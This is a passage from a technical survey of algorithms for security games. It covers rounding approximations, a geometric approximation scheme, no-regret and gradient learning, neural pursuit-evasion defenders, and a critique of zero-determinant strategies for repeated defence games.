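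A bigger problem is that the number of marshals stayed at 10 while the number of flights grew. Ten marshals on schedules of five flights can cover at most 50 flights at a time. If the defender could spread that coverage without following the schedules, and payoffs from −2 to −10 were equally common, the defender's best payoff would be about −5.7 with 300 flights, −7.6 with 900 and −8.9 with 3,500. The real optimum cannot be better than these values, and with no marshals the payoff would be −10.

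At 300 flights, the marshals therefore improve the defender's payoff by at most 4.3, and a 19 percent loss amounts to at least a quarter of that improvement. At 900 flights, they improve it by at most 2.4, and a 5 percent loss amounts to about a sixth of the improvement or more. The loss as a share of the improvement shrinks much more slowly than the percentage loss.

At 3,500 flights, assigning no marshals at all would produce a loss of at most about 12 percent, and might produce none. If the schedules were drawn at random, about a quarter of the flights would be on no schedule, and the attacker could strike one of those with a payoff of −10 whatever the defender did. A tiny loss at this size would therefore be little evidence that rounding works well.

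The screening results are more convincing. The payoffs were between −1 and −1.2 on a scale that runs to −10, so the screener caught almost every attacker, and the 1.49 percent loss was less than 0.02. However, the loss was measured against MGA, which does not always find the optimum.

### An approximation scheme for games on a plane

Some games allow a much better guarantee than the air marshals' game does. In *Security Games on a Plane*, Gan, An and colleagues study a defender who protects targets such as ships or wildlife spread over an open area. Each resource can go anywhere and protects every target within a fixed distance. If that distance is 1 km and two targets are 1.5 km apart, a boat halfway between them protects both, while a boat at either target protects only one.

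Only finitely many of the infinitely many positions need to be considered. If we draw a circle around each target, any two positions inside the same circles protect the same targets, and *n* circles divide the plane into at most about *n*² regions. Solving the game is still NP-hard, even when it is zero-sum, because deciding whether *m* disks can cover *n* points is NP-hard.

For zero-sum games, Gan and colleagues found a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). For any fixed permitted error, a PTAS guarantees a solution within that error in polynomial time, though the exponent of the polynomial may grow as the error shrinks.

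The scheme covers the plane with a square grid and removes every resource whose protected disk crosses a grid line. The unit of length is the diameter of a disk, and the lines are *l* units apart. The grid has *l* possible positions, each shifted from the last by one unit both horizontally and vertically. A disk crosses the vertical lines of at most one of these grids and the horizontal lines of at most one, so it crosses at most two grids. If the defender starts from the optimal strategy, picks one of the *l* grids at random and removes the disks that cross it, each disk is kept with a probability of at least 1 − 2/*l*.

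Every target therefore keeps at least 1 − 2/*l* of its coverage. Gan and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so the defender also keeps at least that share of the optimal payoff. The guarantee is 80 percent when lines are 10 units apart and 98 percent when they are 100 units apart.

The defender does not know the optimal strategy, but can compute the best strategy among those that avoid the grid lines. Each resource now protects targets in only one square of the grid, so each square can be treated separately. Covering a square completely takes at most 2*l*² resources, a number that does not depend on *n*. An algorithm can therefore try every placement within each square, then go through the squares one at a time to find the best way to divide the resources among them. This solves the best-response problem, and the ellipsoid method uses that solution to solve the game.

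Trying every placement takes about *n* to the power 4*l*² steps. At *l* = 10 that is *n* to the power 400, which is polynomial but infeasible even for three targets. Gan and colleagues therefore replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy method backed by a mixed-integer program, and replaced the ellipsoid method with column generation. These changes keep the quality guarantee but lose the polynomial bound on running time. In their experiments with *l* = 10, on games with up to 1,000 targets, this version was about as fast as their exact method on small games and clearly faster on large ones. Its payoffs were usually close to the optimum, far above the guaranteed 80 percent.

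They also proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee every chosen error in time polynomial in both *n* and the inverse of the error. The scheme depends on geometry, because cutting the plane into squares affects only the few disks that cross the lines. Air marshals' schedules can link any flight to any other, and Sinha and colleagues' hardness result rules out such a scheme for these schedules unless P = NP.

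For general-sum games on a plane, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimum within any constant factor unless P = NP. The proof adds a target that the attacker chooses only if every other target has full coverage, so even a tiny shortfall in coverage makes the defender's payoff collapse. Gan and colleagues consider such games rare in practice and give two conditions under which the scheme still works. The first is that the two players' payoffs at each target, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to within ε of 1. In a zero-sum game they add up to exactly 1. The loss is then at most 2ε + 2/*l*. The second is that the defender accepts only strategies with a safety margin in the attacker's payoff. If the margin is larger than 2/*l*, the scheme finds a strategy that keeps all but 2/*l* of the margin and earns at least 1 − 2/*l* of the best payoff possible with the full margin.

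### Newer results

Researchers still use relaxation and rounding outside security. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) solves an LP for a robotaxi company that commits to its assignment of cars before a rival responds, then rounds the solution to a single matching. *Cost Preserving Dependent Rounding for Allocation Problems* (2025) studies ways to round that keep each variable's probability and avoid any error in the total cost.

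The closest newer result for security games is in *Mixed Strategies for Security Games with General Defending Requirements* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which covers targets that need different amounts of protection. For example, a large city needs more vaccine doses than a small one. Suppose cities A and B each need 3 units and city C needs 1. The defender has 4 units and loses 2 if the attacker strikes A or B while it is unprotected, and 1 for C. The relaxed program treats a partly supplied city as partly protected, so it gives A and B 15/8 units each and C a quarter of a unit, for an expected loss of 0.75. Only a fully supplied city is actually protected, so the best strategy protects C and either A or B, chosen at random, and has an expected loss of 1.

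Computing the best strategy is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games where any resource can go to any target. But Bai and colleagues proved that a defender with *R* units can do at least as well as the relaxed program would with *R* minus the largest single requirement. In the example, the relaxed program would have 1 unit and a loss of 1.67, so the guarantee is weak. With 300 units and a largest requirement of 3, the gap in loss between the real strategy and the relaxed one is at most 1 percent of the most valuable target's value.

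The algorithm builds the strategy by repeatedly protecting the targets that are furthest below their coverage in the relaxed solution. When more targets are tied than it can protect at once, it cycles through them until each has been protected the same number of times. For *n* targets, it takes on the order of *n*³ log *n* steps and uses at most on the order of *n*² assignments.

The guarantee disappears if neighbouring targets can share resources, as when a camera at one site also watches the next. Bai and colleagues built examples in which the relaxed solution scores higher than every real strategy, even if the real defender has many times the resources. For these games they proposed a heuristic that adds one assignment at a time to cover the worst-protected targets. With only five assignments, it came close to the optimum in many of their tests.

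*When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) gives a guarantee in terms of extra staff. It studies officers who check for fraud at several locations and fine the people they catch. Each person decides only whether to cheat at their own location, so nobody switches targets when coverage changes. Finding the best allocation is still NP-hard in general. A greedy algorithm achieves at least half the best payoff, and with one more officer it does at least as well as the best allocation without that officer. A defender using the greedy algorithm therefore gains at least as much by hiring one more officer as by finding the exact optimum. In a case study of parking enforcement at Stanford University, the paper's algorithms raised permit earnings by over $300,000 a year, or about 2 percent, over the existing policy.

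Games in which attackers travel along routes need a different kind of rounding, because the chance of catching an attacker depends on which checkpoints appear together. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (2023) considers an attacker who gives up if the expected penalty on every route outweighs the reward. If a route offers a reward of 3 and a penalty of 10, the defender has to catch the attacker there at least 30 percent of the time to deter an attack. The paper studies when a list of checkpoint probabilities can be turned into a mixed strategy that meets this requirement on every route, and uses the results to solve two variants of the game.

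*Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) gives an algorithm for zero-sum games on networks where players have diminishing returns, such as a defender who gains less from each extra checkpoint. It guarantees (1 − 1/*e*)², or about 40 percent, of the optimal payoff. Its running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning polynomial in the values of the numbers in the problem but not in the number of digits needed to write them. In Wilder's experiments, the strategies were close to optimal, and the algorithm handled much larger networks than earlier methods could.

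## Learning and gradient methods

Learning and gradient methods start from any strategy and improve it in many small steps, whereas relaxation and rounding produce one strategy without improving it further. A defender who runs out of time while using a learning or gradient method therefore still has a strategy to use.

### No-regret learning

In no-regret learning, a computer plays both sides of the game repeatedly. After each round, it calculates how well each player's pure strategies would have done so far and shifts that player's probabilities towards the better ones. The classic rule, randomised weighted majority, gives a pure strategy *s* a probability proportional to β^(ℓ(*s*)), where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ(*s*) is the total loss *s* would have suffered so far, counting gains as negative losses.

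Suppose one resource protects two targets in a zero-sum game. The defender loses 2 if the attacker strikes target A uncovered, 1 if the attacker strikes target B uncovered, and nothing if the target is covered. The defender's best strategy is to cover A two-thirds of the time, which gives an expected loss of 2/3 whichever target the attacker strikes. With β = 1/2, each unit of loss halves a strategy's weight. Both players start at 50-50, and this version updates the weights using expected losses. In the first round, covering A has an expected loss of 0.5 and covering B has an expected loss of 1, so their weights become 0.71 and 0.5. The defender then covers A with probability 0.71/1.21, or 0.59.

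| Round | Defender covers A | Attacker strikes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The fifth strategy is poor because an attacker who strikes B gains 0.89. The average of the five covers A 70 percent of the time and loses at most 0.70. The players' strategies keep moving around the equilibrium, while the average approaches it. The average does not improve in every round, and after two more rounds its maximum loss rises to 0.76, because β = 1/2 makes the steps large. The theory uses a β closer to 1 when the players plan to play more rounds.

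A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds than the player did. With *N* pure strategies and payoffs no larger than *L*, the total regret after *T* rounds is at most proportional to *L*√(*T* log *N*). Dividing by *T* gives the average regret, which limits how far the average strategies are from equilibrium. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of *L*² log *N* / ε² rounds.

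The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, *N*. With 100 targets and 10 resources there are 17 trillion assignments, but log *N* is only about 30, so reaching an error of 1 percent of *L* takes some 300,000 rounds, times a constant. Going to 200 targets and 20 resources multiplies the number of assignments by 93 trillion but only doubles the number of rounds. Reducing the error has a larger effect, since an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

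### Sampling an assignment without listing them all

Each round still requires a random draw from 17 trillion weighted assignments. In *Sampling Equilibria*, Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) showed how to make this draw without listing every assignment. The benefit of an assignment is the sum of the benefits at its targets, so its weight is the product of the weights of its targets. If the weights of the five terminals are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, guarding terminals 1 and 2 has weight 8 and guarding terminals 4 and 5 has weight 1.

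The algorithm draws an assignment by a random walk. At each step it removes one target at random, then chooses a replacement from all the targets that would keep the assignment valid, with probability proportional to weight. If the teams are at terminals 1 and 4 and the walk drops terminal 4, the replacement is terminal 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and terminal 4 or 5 with probability 1/6 each. The number of steps needed for a nearly exact draw from the right distribution grows only slightly faster than the number of resources, *k*.

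Mathematicians have proved that the walk settles this fast if the sets of targets that the defender can protect form a matroid. This requires that whenever one protectable set is larger than another, the defender can add some new target from the larger set to the smaller one and still protect every target in it. The condition holds when any resource can cover any target, and also when each dog team can work only in certain terminals. It fails for most schedules. For example, if one marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4, then {1, 2} and {3} are both protectable, but neither flight 1 nor flight 2 can be added to {3}.

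The time per round can be polylogarithmic in the number of targets *n*, meaning bounded by a power of log *n*. A target's weight for the defender changes only when the attacker strikes it, so after *T* rounds at most *T* targets have a weight other than 1, and the algorithm handles the rest as a group. The attacker's weights allow a similar shortcut if many targets share the same payoffs. If every target has its own payoffs, as in most real security games, the time per round grows at least in proportion to *n*.

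For a fixed error, Beaglehole and colleagues give the total time as roughly *k*³ log³ *n* steps, against *n*⁴*k*² for an earlier exact method. Their full bound also contains the factor (*L*/ε)⁴, which is 10⁸ for an error of 1 percent. With that factor and 10 resources, their method takes about 3 × 10¹³ steps against 10¹⁴ for 1,000 targets, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ against 10²⁶ for a million targets. These figures ignore constants, and the paper gives no timings for security games. The method has little use for the basic game, since ORIGAMI is exact and far faster. It is more interesting for games with a matroid constraint that ORIGAMI cannot handle.

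### What the defender gets from a learned equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching, the defender's average strategy is within 2ε of the best possible, even against an attacker who has studied it. The defender can store the assignments drawn during learning and pick one at random each morning.

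In a general-sum game, learning reaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over pairs of an assignment and a target. If a coordinator drew a pair from this distribution and told each player which part to play, neither player would do better by refusing in advance and always playing one fixed strategy. Police and terrorists have no such coordinator, so the defender can use only the average coverage from the result.

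In one general-sum game, the defender loses 10 from an uncovered strike on target A and 1 from an uncovered strike on target B, while either is worth 1 to the attacker. In the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium, the defender covers each target half the time and the attacker strikes A one time in eleven, giving the defender a payoff of −0.91. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) has the same coverage, but learning only approximates it. Even a small shortfall in coverage at A makes the attacker strike there, so a defender would have to add a safety margin before using the result.

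Learning can also miss all the benefit of commitment. In the small game where a row player chooses A or B and a column player chooses C or D, A always gives the row player 1 more than B, so any no-regret learner ends up playing A and gets a payoff of 2. Committing to play A two-thirds of the time gives the row player 3.67.

### Gradient ascent against a smoothed attacker

Gradient ascent searches for the best commitment directly, by repeatedly making the small change in the defender's strategy that would raise the payoff fastest. The attacker's sudden switches between targets make this harder, because the gradient on one side of a switch does not reflect the drop in payoff on the other.

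The usual remedy is to replace the attacker with a smoother one, who strikes each target with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). This attacker spreads strikes widely when τ is large and concentrates on the best target as τ approaches zero. The table shows the best coverage of A against the smoothed attacker in the general-sum game with losses of 10 and 1, and how well that coverage performs against the original attacker.

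| τ | Best coverage of A | Defender's payoff against a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.534 | −0.534 |
| 0.001 | 0.505 | −0.505 |
| exact SSE | 0.5 | −0.5 if the tie goes the defender's way |

The smoothed answers include a safety margin, since the smoothed attacker sometimes strikes A even when B is slightly better.

Smoothing does not remove local maxima, which are strategies that no small change improves even though a better strategy exists elsewhere. In the row player's game, a search that starts with a probability of A above 2/3 climbs to always playing A, for a payoff of 2, while one that starts lower climbs to 2/3 and earns 3.67. About a third of random starting points lead to the lower payoff, so ten independent searches would all fail only about once in 59,000 tries, but the corresponding odds in a large game are unknown.

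Sinha uses a gradient method for games in which both players dislike risk and the payoffs depend partly on chance, for example on where the elephants are that day. On the measure he mostly uses, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral player, 0.38 to a player with a risk-aversion setting of 1, and 0.14 to a player with a setting of 5. A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to randomise over several targets, as an investor spreads money over several shares. Solving one linear program (LP) per target then fails, because the attacker's best response need not be a single target.

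At each step, his algorithm computes the smoothed attacker's response to the current coverage, solves a system of linear equations to find how that response would change with the coverage, and moves the coverage in the direction that increases the defender's payoff. If the payoff rises too little, the algorithm halves the step size. τ falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 over up to 20,000 steps. The algorithm runs from ten starting points, scores each result against the unsmoothed attacker, and keeps the best.

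Sinha proves that the result can be as close to the optimum as desired if τ is small enough, provided at least one search reaches the global maximum of the smoothed problem. The algorithm cannot check that condition, only that no small step would improve the strategy.

### How strong the hardness result is

No polynomial-time method can always meet that condition unless P = NP, because Sinha proved that even coming within some fixed error of the optimum is NP-hard in his model.

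The proof starts from the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Even a close approximation is NP-hard when every point has three links. In the game, the first player's probabilities place each point in one of the two groups. The second player has two options for every link, and the best way to hedge gives those options a total probability proportional to the difference between the link's two ends. The first player earns the most when the second player chooses link options, so a nearly optimal commitment gives a nearly optimal split.

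The constants in the proof give a fixed error of about 1/40,000 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a strategy within 1 percent, which would be precise enough for police work. The game in the proof also differs from a security game because its payoffs do not depend on whether a target is covered. The theorem therefore does not settle whether this model is hard for security games in particular.

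### The gradient experiments

Sinha tested the method on random security games with 40, 100, 200 and 400 targets, and 50, 100 or 200 possible states of the world. The defender had half as many resources as targets, the ratio at which Jain and colleagues found that games took longest to solve. He generated five games of each size and compared the gradient method with an exact program solved by Gurobi, with a limit of about an hour per game on a laptop.

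On small and medium games, the gradient method and Gurobi reached comparable payoffs, but the gradient method finished much sooner. On the largest games, both reached the time limit and neither was consistently better, though Gurobi's results varied much more from game to game. Neither had finished on these games, so the comparisons do not show how close either came to the optimum. The random games did not necessarily satisfy one of the conditions for the theoretical guarantee.

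Four hundred targets in an hour is slow compared with the million that ORIGAMI handled in 2009, but ORIGAMI's attacker is risk-neutral and always strikes a single target. Whether the richer model is worth the extra time depends on how much risk attitudes matter. Sinha examined this using data on elephants in Lobéké National Park, with ten targets and two patrols. A risk-neutral attacker always struck the same target, but at a risk aversion of 1 the most popular target received only 27 percent of the strikes, and at 5 it received 17.5 percent.

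He then computed strategies from the first 70 percent of the elephant data and tested them on the rest. Accounting for risk did almost no harm compared with ignoring it. The gains were clearest when the attacker was very risk-averse and each patrol could visit only one target, and close to zero when a patrol could visit several.

### Neural networks for chases on road maps

In many network games, the police can react while a suspect is fleeing, so a strategy must specify a move for every possible situation. There are too many situations to list, but a neural network can replace the list. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a situation, such as everyone's current position, into probabilities for the next move. Training adjusts these numbers after simulated chases to make successful moves more likely.

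In *NSGZero*, Xue, An and Yeo (2022) trained three networks for the defender. One predicts the attacker's next move, one estimates the chance of a capture, and one proposes moves for each patrol. Before every move, the program uses them to search possible continuations, as AlphaGo did in Go. Each patrol chooses its own move, so the program doesn't have to consider every combination of the patrols' moves.

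Xue and colleagues tested their trained defender strategies on road grids of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 junctions by trying every route the attacker might take. Against the attacker's best route, the defender caught the attacker about 88 percent of the time on the smaller grid and 95 percent on the larger one, so the strategies were at most 12 and 5 percentage points below the optimum. An earlier neural method, NSG-NFSP, reached 54 and 48 percent after ten times as much training.

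The maps of Manhattan and Singapore had too many routes to test them all, so the reported score is the lowest the defender got against any shortest route or an attacker trained to beat it. With three to eight patrols, the defender caught these attackers 17 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 26 percent for patrols that moved at random. A stronger attacker might escape more often, so the true worst case could be lower than the reported one.

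A change in the starting positions usually requires retraining. *Grasper* (Li, Černý and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with two networks. The first takes the map, exits and starting positions as input, and the second outputs the parameters of the pursuers' network. The first tenth of the pre-training, which drew on a set of 1,000 games, took just under three hours. Brief further training with policy-space response oracles (PSRO) then adapts the pursuers' network to a new game. PSRO is a version of double oracle that finds each best response by training instead of exact search.

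That substitution removes the proof of optimality, because when training finds no improvement, there may be none, or the training may have failed.

Li and colleagues used maps of 100 to 372 junctions, with five pursuers, eight exits and at most ten moves. On a 10 by 10 grid, the pursuers stopped the evader about 95 percent of the time in games from the training set and 72 percent in new ones. Li and colleagues chose both groups of games by how well the pursuers did before further training, so the averages do not describe typical games. The evader always took a shortest route to an exit. The paper calls this the worst case for the pursuers, but an evader who knew where they tended to wait might prefer a detour.

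*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) trains one set of pursuers on many maps against opponents that play equilibrium strategies. It reports that on new maps, with no further training, these pursuers matched or beat Grasper after its extra training.

### Checking a trained defender

In *GraphChase*, Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025) put five neural methods on one platform and tested them on small grids where four officers chased one suspect and the best possible capture rate was known.

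| Method | 5 × 5, best rate 0.5 | 5 × 5, best rate 1 | 7 × 7, best rate 0.5 | 7 × 7, best rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with pre-training | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Grasper | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| NSGZero | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| CFR-MIX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Even these scores are estimates. For each exit, the platform samples several routes and averages the capture rate over them. The score is the lowest of these averages. If the police catch 90 percent of suspects on two routes to an exit and 30 percent on a third, the average is 70 percent, but a suspect who knows these rates will take the third route and be caught only 30 percent of the time.

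On real maps, scores ranged from nearly perfect to almost zero. In Mumbai, with 71 junctions, three of the four methods tested scored above 0.92. On a map of Times Square with 242 junctions, none scored above 0.005. When the optimum is unknown, a low score could mean either that the method found a bad strategy or that no strategy would do well.

The trained officers also performed badly when the game changed. On the 7 by 7 grid with a best rate of 1, Zhuang and colleagues doubled the time limit from four steps to eight without retraining, and the best method's score fell from 0.996 to 0.077. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since a suspect with more time is harder to stop. On a Mumbai map with real travel times, a simple rule that sends officers to threatened exits caught every suspect who also followed a simple rule, but only 2.9 percent of suspects controlled by a trained network.

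Grid size also limited these methods. None finished training on a 100 by 100 grid within several days, and a run on a 30 by 30 grid was still listing the suspect's possible routes after two days.

*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) builds each route one junction at a time, which avoids listing every route. If the neural network gives the first turn a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.4, a route made of those two turns has a probability of 0.2. The game is the one with fixed checkpoints and a single chosen route. Training uses gradient descent on a quantity whose slope is zero exactly when all of a player's options are equally good, counting a small bonus for randomness, as they are in equilibrium.

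Where they could list every option, they measured the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero only in equilibrium. On a network of 64 junctions with up to 20,029 routes, their method's final gap was about as small as that of a method that lists every option, and far smaller than PSRO's. On a network of 10,000 junctions and 31,660 roads, they could not compute the gap and showed only that their method did better than PSRO.

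The proof shows that the route-by-route version has an equilibrium wherever the original training method does, but it does not show that training reaches that equilibrium. In one test, the program got stuck at a worse strategy when it ran without a step that forces it to try less likely options.

The comparison also leaves out exact solvers. In 2013, SNARES found optimal checkpoints for all of Mumbai, a network of 9,503 junctions, although its attacker could take a route of any length. Exact methods could also help check a trained defender. An exact program could take a thousand checkpoint placements sampled from the defender's strategy and search for the route most likely to evade a placement picked at random from that sample. This search is NP-hard and might take a long time with so many placements, but it would find the true worst case for those thousand, even if training had missed it.

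## Zero-determinant strategies for repeated games

A defender who protects the same targets every day can react to what the attacker did the day before. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, propose reactive strategies for computer networks whose defenders keep moving protection from one device to another. They report that these strategies defend almost as well as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). For K targets, computing a reactive strategy takes a number of steps proportional to K³, while computing an exact SSE of the repeated game can take up to 2^(K³) steps. With 15 targets, K³ is 3,375 and 2^(K³) has more than a thousand digits.

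The method is fast, but most games with five or more targets have no zero-determinant strategy. In ordinary security games, the strategies that do exist protect no better than a plan for the worst case, which a single linear program (LP) can find.

### Forcing a relation between payoffs

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant (ZD) strategies in 2012 while studying the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One ZD strategy is to always copy the other player's last move, which gives both players the same long-run payoff, as Dimou and McAvoy (2025) explain in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*. Other ZD strategies favor the player who uses them, for example by ensuring that that player's gain over mutual defection is three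 times the opponent's.

In Cheng and colleagues' game, the defender uses a resource to protect one of K targets in each round, and the attacker strikes one. The game repeats forever, and each player cares about their average payoff. The defender's odds of protecting each target depend only on where the resource was and where the attacker struck in the previous round.

To build a ZD strategy, the defender picks three numbers, α, β and γ, which give every round a balance:

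balance = α × (defender's payoff) + β × (attacker's payoff) + γ

The defender also gives every target a score. After each round, the defender draws the next target at random, with probabilities chosen so that its expected score equals the last target's score plus the round's balance.

The balances therefore add up, on average, to the change in the score since the first round. That change cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so the average balance per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. In the long run, α × (defender's average payoff) + β × (attacker's average payoff) + γ = 0, whatever the attacker does. Press and Dyson proved this using a determinant that equals zero, which gave the strategies their name. Earlier work assumed that the long-run averages converge. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026)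 drops that assumption and states the guarantee as an inequality.

In the two-target game, the defender loses 10 from an uncovered strike on A and 1 from an uncovered strike on B. The attacker gains 1 from either, and a covered strike gives both players 0. Let α = 1/4, β = 1 and γ = 0, with scores of 0 for A and 3 for B. The balance is 0 after a covered strike, −1.5 after an uncovered strike on A and 0.75 after an uncovered strike on B. The rule for the scores then determines the whole strategy.

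| Last round | Next round |
|---|---|
| Attacker struck A, resource at A | A |
| Attacker struck B, resource at B | B |
| Attacker struck A, resource at B | A or B, with equal probability |
| Attacker struck B, resource at A | A with probability 3/4, B with probability 1/4 |

In the third row, for example, the score was 3 and the balance was −1.5, so the expected next score must be 1.5, which requires an equal chance of 0 and 3. The strategy forces the defender's average loss to be exactly four times the attacker's average gain.

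| Attacker's behaviour | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always strikes A, or always strikes B | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 0.5 | 2 |
| Strikes one target until caught there, then switches to the other | 0.75 | 3 |

The last row is the attacker's best response. The ratio holds in every row, but a defender who covers A with probability 0.51 regardless of past play loses only 0.51.

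### Cheng and colleagues' method

Their first theorem states when a ZD strategy exists. The expected next score must lie between the lowest score, which they set to 0, and the highest, φmax. A covered strike on target *k* happens only when the resource is at *k*, and an uncovered one when it is anywhere else. A strategy exists for a given α, β and γ if and only if some set of scores satisfies two conditions at every target:

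- the balance of a covered strike on *k* lies between −φₖ and φmax − φₖ, where φₖ is the score of *k*;
- the balance of an uncovered strike on *k* lies between minus the lowest score among the other targets and φmax minus the highest score among them.

Their second theorem is that a ZD strategy never gives the defender more than the SSE does against an attacker who plays a best response. This follows from the definition of the SSE. They call a ZD strategy ideal if it matches the SSE and optimal if it is the best ZD strategy available.

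The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose α, β and γ. A small program with K + 4 linear conditions checks for an ideal strategy. If there is none, a second program with five variables looks for the optimal one.
2. Compute scores for the targets from explicit formulas.
3. Work out the odds for the next round, one target at a time.

The strategy consists of K³ probabilities, one for each target after each of the K² possible outcomes of the previous round, so any method needs at least about K³ steps to write it down.

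Cheng and colleagues timed the algorithm against a mixed-integer program for the SSE on 50 random games of each size. The SSE program took much longer at every size from 2 to 15 targets, and the gap grew quickly in a second test with more targets.

These tests measured only time. Cheng and colleagues compared payoffs in a separate example, a network of connected devices such as sensors, where they varied the cost of moving the protection and the attacker's costs. The SSE was usually better than the ZD strategy, but the gap was always small, and in some settings the two were equal. The paper does not give the number of devices in the network, so it provides no evidence about how well ZD strategies defend at the sizes where the SSE program becomes too slow.

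### All but two targets on one line

The existence condition is much stricter than it looks. Let H be the target with the highest score and L the target with the lowest. Wherever the attacker strikes, the balance cannot be negative when the resource is at L, because the expected score cannot fall, and it cannot be positive when the resource is at H, because the score cannot rise.

Now suppose the attacker strikes a third target. The strike is uncovered whether the resource is at H or at L, and both players' payoffs are the same in the two cases. The balance must therefore be at least zero and at most zero, so it is exactly zero. This holds for every target except H and L:

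α × (defender's uncovered payoff) + β × (attacker's uncovered payoff) + γ = 0

That is the equation of a straight line, so if we plot each target as a point whose coordinates are the two players' uncovered payoffs, all but two of the points must lie on one line.

Ueda (2022) reaches the same conclusion by a different method in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*. He proved that a player has a ZD strategy in a repeated game only if one of the player's actions never makes the balance positive and another never makes it negative. In a security game, these actions are protecting H and protecting L. Rock-paper-scissors has no such pair of actions, so it has no ZD strategy. Cheng and colleagues' second program contains the same equation for all but two targets, but they do not discuss how rarely a game satisfies it.

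The line has to pass through two points when there are four targets and three points when there are five. A line through two points always exists, though H and L must still meet their own conditions. The five-terminal airport with one dog team has the uncovered payoffs (−10, 10), (−7, 9), (−9, 8), (−3, 6) and (−6, 5). No three of these lie on a line, so the defender has no ZD strategy in that game.

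If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, three points fall on one line with probability zero, and a ZD strategy in a game with 15 targets would require 13 points on one line. Unless Cheng and colleagues gave their random games some special structure, which they do not describe, nearly all the games with five or more targets had no ZD strategy for the algorithm to find.

The algorithm can still return an answer, because α = β = γ = 0 satisfies the conditions of both programs in every game. With these values every balance and score is zero, the enforced relation is 0 = 0, and the third step divides by zero. Cheng and colleagues do not rule out this solution or explain how their code treats it. The timings at larger sizes show that the algorithm stops quickly, but not that it finds a useful defence.

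The device network has a related problem. In Cheng and colleagues' payoffs, a covered strike gives the defender S more than an uncovered one and the attacker R less, and these differences are the same at every device. Covering any device therefore changes the balance by the same amount, αS − βR. Since covering H must not raise the balance and covering L must not lower it, this change must be zero. Every balance is then zero, covered or not, which requires R × (defender's payoff) + S × (attacker's payoff) to be the same in every possible outcome. In that case every defence enforces the relation, including never moving the resource.

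With the printed payoffs, the theory yields no ZD strategy that controls anything. The small gap in payoffs must come from strategies that the printed formulas do not determine, so it provides little evidence about ZD strategies.

### What the relation does to the defender

The conditions at H and L also restrict which relations a defender can force. Covering H must not raise the balance, and covering L must not lower it. In an ordinary security game, covering any target raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. If α and β had opposite signs, or if one were zero, covering any target would move the balance in the same direction, so both conditions can hold only if α and β have the same sign.

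The relation then makes the players' interests exactly opposed, because every gain for the attacker lowers the defender's payoff by a fixed multiple of that gain. The defender cannot use one of these strategies to make the two payoffs rise together, or to fix the attacker's payoff whatever the attacker does, as an "equalizer" does in the prisoner's dilemma. The program for ideal strategies requires α and β to have opposite signs or be zero, so in ordinary security games its only solution is α = β = γ = 0. Cheng and colleagues' conditions for an ideal equalizer also rule one out in these games, since they require a target where the attacker does at least as well against protection as without it.

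In a zero-sum game, the relation becomes (α − β) × (defender's payoff) + γ = 0. If α and β differed, the defender would be fixing their own payoff at a constant, which is impossible because covering would again move the balance in the same direction at every target. So α equals β, γ is zero, and the enforced relation is that the two payoffs add up to zero. This is true whatever strategies the players choose, and Ueda's definition excludes relations of this kind.

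In a general-sum game, a ZD strategy that forces a trade-off between the players' payoffs puts the defender at a disadvantage. The attacker's best response is then also the worst one for the defender, so the defender gets at most their maximin payoff. A single LP computes the coverage that guarantees this payoff. Cheng and colleagues' theorem that a ZD strategy never beats the SSE is true, but the maximin payoff is a tighter upper bound in these games.

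In the two-target game, the defender loses 0.91 with the worst-case plan, which covers A with probability 10/11, and 0.5 in the SSE. The defender can force any ratio from 1 to 10 between the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. The best of these ZD strategies has a ratio of 1 and loses 1 per round, the same as always guarding A.

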